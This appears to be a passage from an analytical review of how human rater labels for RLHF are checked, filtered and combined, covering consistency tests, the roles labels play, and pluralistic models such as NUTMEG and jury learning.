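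Asking a rater to confirm or explain her choice is a much weaker test. *Aligning to Illusions* had 50 raters justify each choice while viewing the response they had selected, but four times per rater the page showed the rejected response instead. The raters missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and their justifications were as long as those for unswapped choices. One rater had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the substitute, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a label reflects a considered opinion. The page never showed the two responses side by side, so the raters might still have made the same choices on a true repeat.

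### Does removing inconsistent raters improve the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested consistency in two datasets of scores. In PRISM, people talked with language models and scored the responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm).

The team looked for similar prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of a rater's usual shifts. They found such a gap in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, so in the others the rater may have liked one response better. In 44 pairs, the prompt, response and model were all the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

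Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which topics people could have preferences about. For example, they counted every greeting or thank-you as a non-attitude. The matching also ignored the rest of the conversation, which might have given someone a reason to score the same reply differently.

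The 673 observations from PluriHarms on the effect of rewording come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered three of the pairs equivalent, and on these, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average score for the first wording was also 15 points higher. Raters may have reacted to superficial wording or seen a real difference that the researchers missed. A rewording test always depends on someone's judgement that two versions mean the same thing.

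For their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the team kept the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her scores drawn at random}}$$

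A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of her scores. The team then split the raters at the median ratio.

The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and her average harm score was −0.65. If the halves are equal in size, filtering out the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. The shift is given in the abstract as over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves.

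To see how filtering affects verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50. They report that filtering flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when all five raters came from the consistent half and 11 when all came from the inconsistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% and the total of 28 is 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine the two counts. The paper does not explain the difference.

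These flips don't show that the new verdicts are better, because a careful rater can get a poor ratio. Li and colleagues built the prompts to range from harmless to very harmful. Suppose one rater scores every prompt exactly by its intended harm, and each theme contains the full range. Her scores vary as much within themes as overall, so her ratio is close to 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Another rater gives 90 to everything about children and 30 to everything about finance. Her ratio is 0, although she has ignored every difference between prompts on the same theme. Real prompts are spread less evenly over the themes, but the ratio still doesn't distinguish a rater who draws distinctions within a theme from one who answers erratically.

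The filter also removes the more lenient half of the raters, so borderline prompts would probably become "harmful" even if every rater had been perfectly consistent. A ceiling on the scale could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. A strict rater may score nearly everything about child harm close to 100, which leaves little room for variation within that theme.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that large score gaps between similar prompts remained common when they changed the similarity threshold or adjusted for the spread of each rater's scores. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so the filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group. But they report no comparison with removing raters at random, which matters because PluriHarms concentrates on borderline prompts. If 52 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, removing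 50 raters at random will reverse the majority about a quarter of the time. Another useful control would remove raters as lenient as those filtered out, regardless of their consistency. The paper also has no independent judgement of which verdicts are right, and it doesn't establish whether filtering improves a reward model.

A filter based on true repeats would avoid the problem with themes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each one, and estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost of a typical project. But if a rater gives the same answer on a repeat 85% of the time, 20 repeats measure her consistency with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

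### What the labels are for

Even a perfect test of consistency would not settle how much Olga's vote should count. That depends on the role of the labels. The two roles that Coyne sees in the work of Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues are extension of the designers' judgement and evidence, which may concern the world or what a community prefers. In a third role, authority, raters have a right to help decide how the model behaves, as representatives of the wider population. Coyne derives rules for choosing, checking and combining raters from each role, and the rules suggest quite different weights:

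| Role of the labels | What makes a label wrong | What the weight should depend on | Raters who like detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | The designers would have chosen differently | Agreement with the designers | Low weight only if the designers like brief answers |
| Evidence about the world | The chosen claim is false | Accuracy on the subject | No penalty for their taste |
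| Evidence about what people prefer | It misreports people's preferences | Attention, and how well the raters match the population | 30% of the total weight |
| Authority of those consulted | Arguably, only that the rater did not mean it | Fair representation | An equal say, though the majority may outvote them |

If the designers like detail, extension would give the 70% majority less weight. A one-truth model estimated from votes alone can't do this because it has no information about the designers' preferences.

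When labels are evidence about people's preferences, weights can make the mix of raters match the mix of users. If 30% of users like detail but only 15% of raters do, each rater who likes detail should get a weight of 2 and every other rater a weight of 0.82. These weights don't depend on reliability. It still makes sense to exclude Mia's coin flips, since they contain no information about anyone's preferences, but agreement with the majority is the wrong way to identify them.

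If raters are consulted because they have the authority to decide as representatives, removing them for dissenting defeats the purpose of consulting them. Coyne calls such conflicts "self-defeat" and warns against checking representatives by their agreement with one another. He treats majority rule as the usual way to settle a dispute but not as final, since the same minority could lose every time.

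The right role for raters depends on the question. Coyne would let designers decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, and would treat labels on medication doses as evidence about facts. Whether it is offensive to reproduce words from popular songs depends on community standards. For political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, he favours giving raters the authority to decide. A single label for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves raters unsure whose standard to apply, so he recommends separate questions and procedures for each quality. This would complicate training, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

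### Models with more than one right answer

When several opinions are legitimate, a model can estimate each group's answer separately. NUTMEG, the method that Ivey and colleagues propose, does this for groups that the researcher specifies. If $T_{ik}$ is the right answer to item $i$ for group $k$, a rater $j$ in that group gives label $\ell$ with probability

$$P(\ell)=\theta_j\,\mathbf 1[\ell=T_{ik}]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(\ell)$$

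Here $\theta_j$ is the chance that rater $j$ answers seriously, $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the label matches her group's answer and 0 otherwise, and $\xi_j$ describes how she labels when she doesn't answer seriously. In the invented population, raters in both groups could have a $\theta$ of 1. Mia's would be about 0.6 even if she were in the right group, because her coin flips don't depend on any group's answers.

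In the simulation, NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. When the minority made up 30% of raters and the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's answers from five labels per item. Copying the majority's answers would have scored about 80%, since the groups agreed on the other items. When the minority made up only 10% of raters, NUTMEG did not reach 92% even with 15 labels per item. Five randomly chosen raters include nobody from such a minority 59% of the time, so recruiting more people from the minority helps more than adding raters at random.

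In tests on real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped raters by gender, age, race or education and trained classifiers to predict each group's labels. NUTMEG improved the predictions for politeness, but none of the methods differed significantly for offensiveness. They take the offensiveness result to mean that the groups did not differ systematically in how they rated it.

Demographic groups can be a poor guide to opinion. In the PluriHarms data, Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm scores, or 6.9% when interactions between traits were included. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Much of the remaining disagreement is presumably between people with similar measured traits. One could instead infer groups from the votes, for example by looking for raters who agree unusually often. Ivey and colleagues suggest this but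 did not test it.

Other models estimate a distribution of preferences instead of a fixed set of groups. One example is the reward model Zhang and colleagues used to predict disputes, which gives each response a mean and a standard deviation. To recover the distribution, such models need information about who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without it, no M-estimator can reliably recover how much the quality gap varies between people, however large the dataset. M-estimators are methods that fit a model by minimizing a total loss, as ordinary reward-model training does.

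Like the 3-to-2 vote, an even split is ambiguous. It could come from two firm camps or from indifferent raters who pick at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that a better estimator cannot recover such distinctions from anonymous two-way labels, and considers what additional data would reveal them. Asking each rater the same question again would separate these two cases, because firm raters would always repeat their answer and indifferent ones would repeat it half the time. An option to abstain would also separate them, if indifferent raters used it.

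*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden types of rater, but isolated pairwise choices cannot. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone ranked at random. But B never comes first, while random rankings would put it first a third of the time. Labels that include a rater's identity can provide similar evidence by linking her choices across comparisons.

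Once a developer has separate estimates, someone must decide how to use them. Coyne gives jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues, as an example of authority. In this method, a model predicts each rater's label, and the developer chooses which people or groups sit on the jury. Under majority rule, a jury of seven raters who like brief answers and three who like detail will choose the brief answer every time. The minority's preferences affect the result only if the developer changes the jury or the voting rule, or lets the model answer different users differently.
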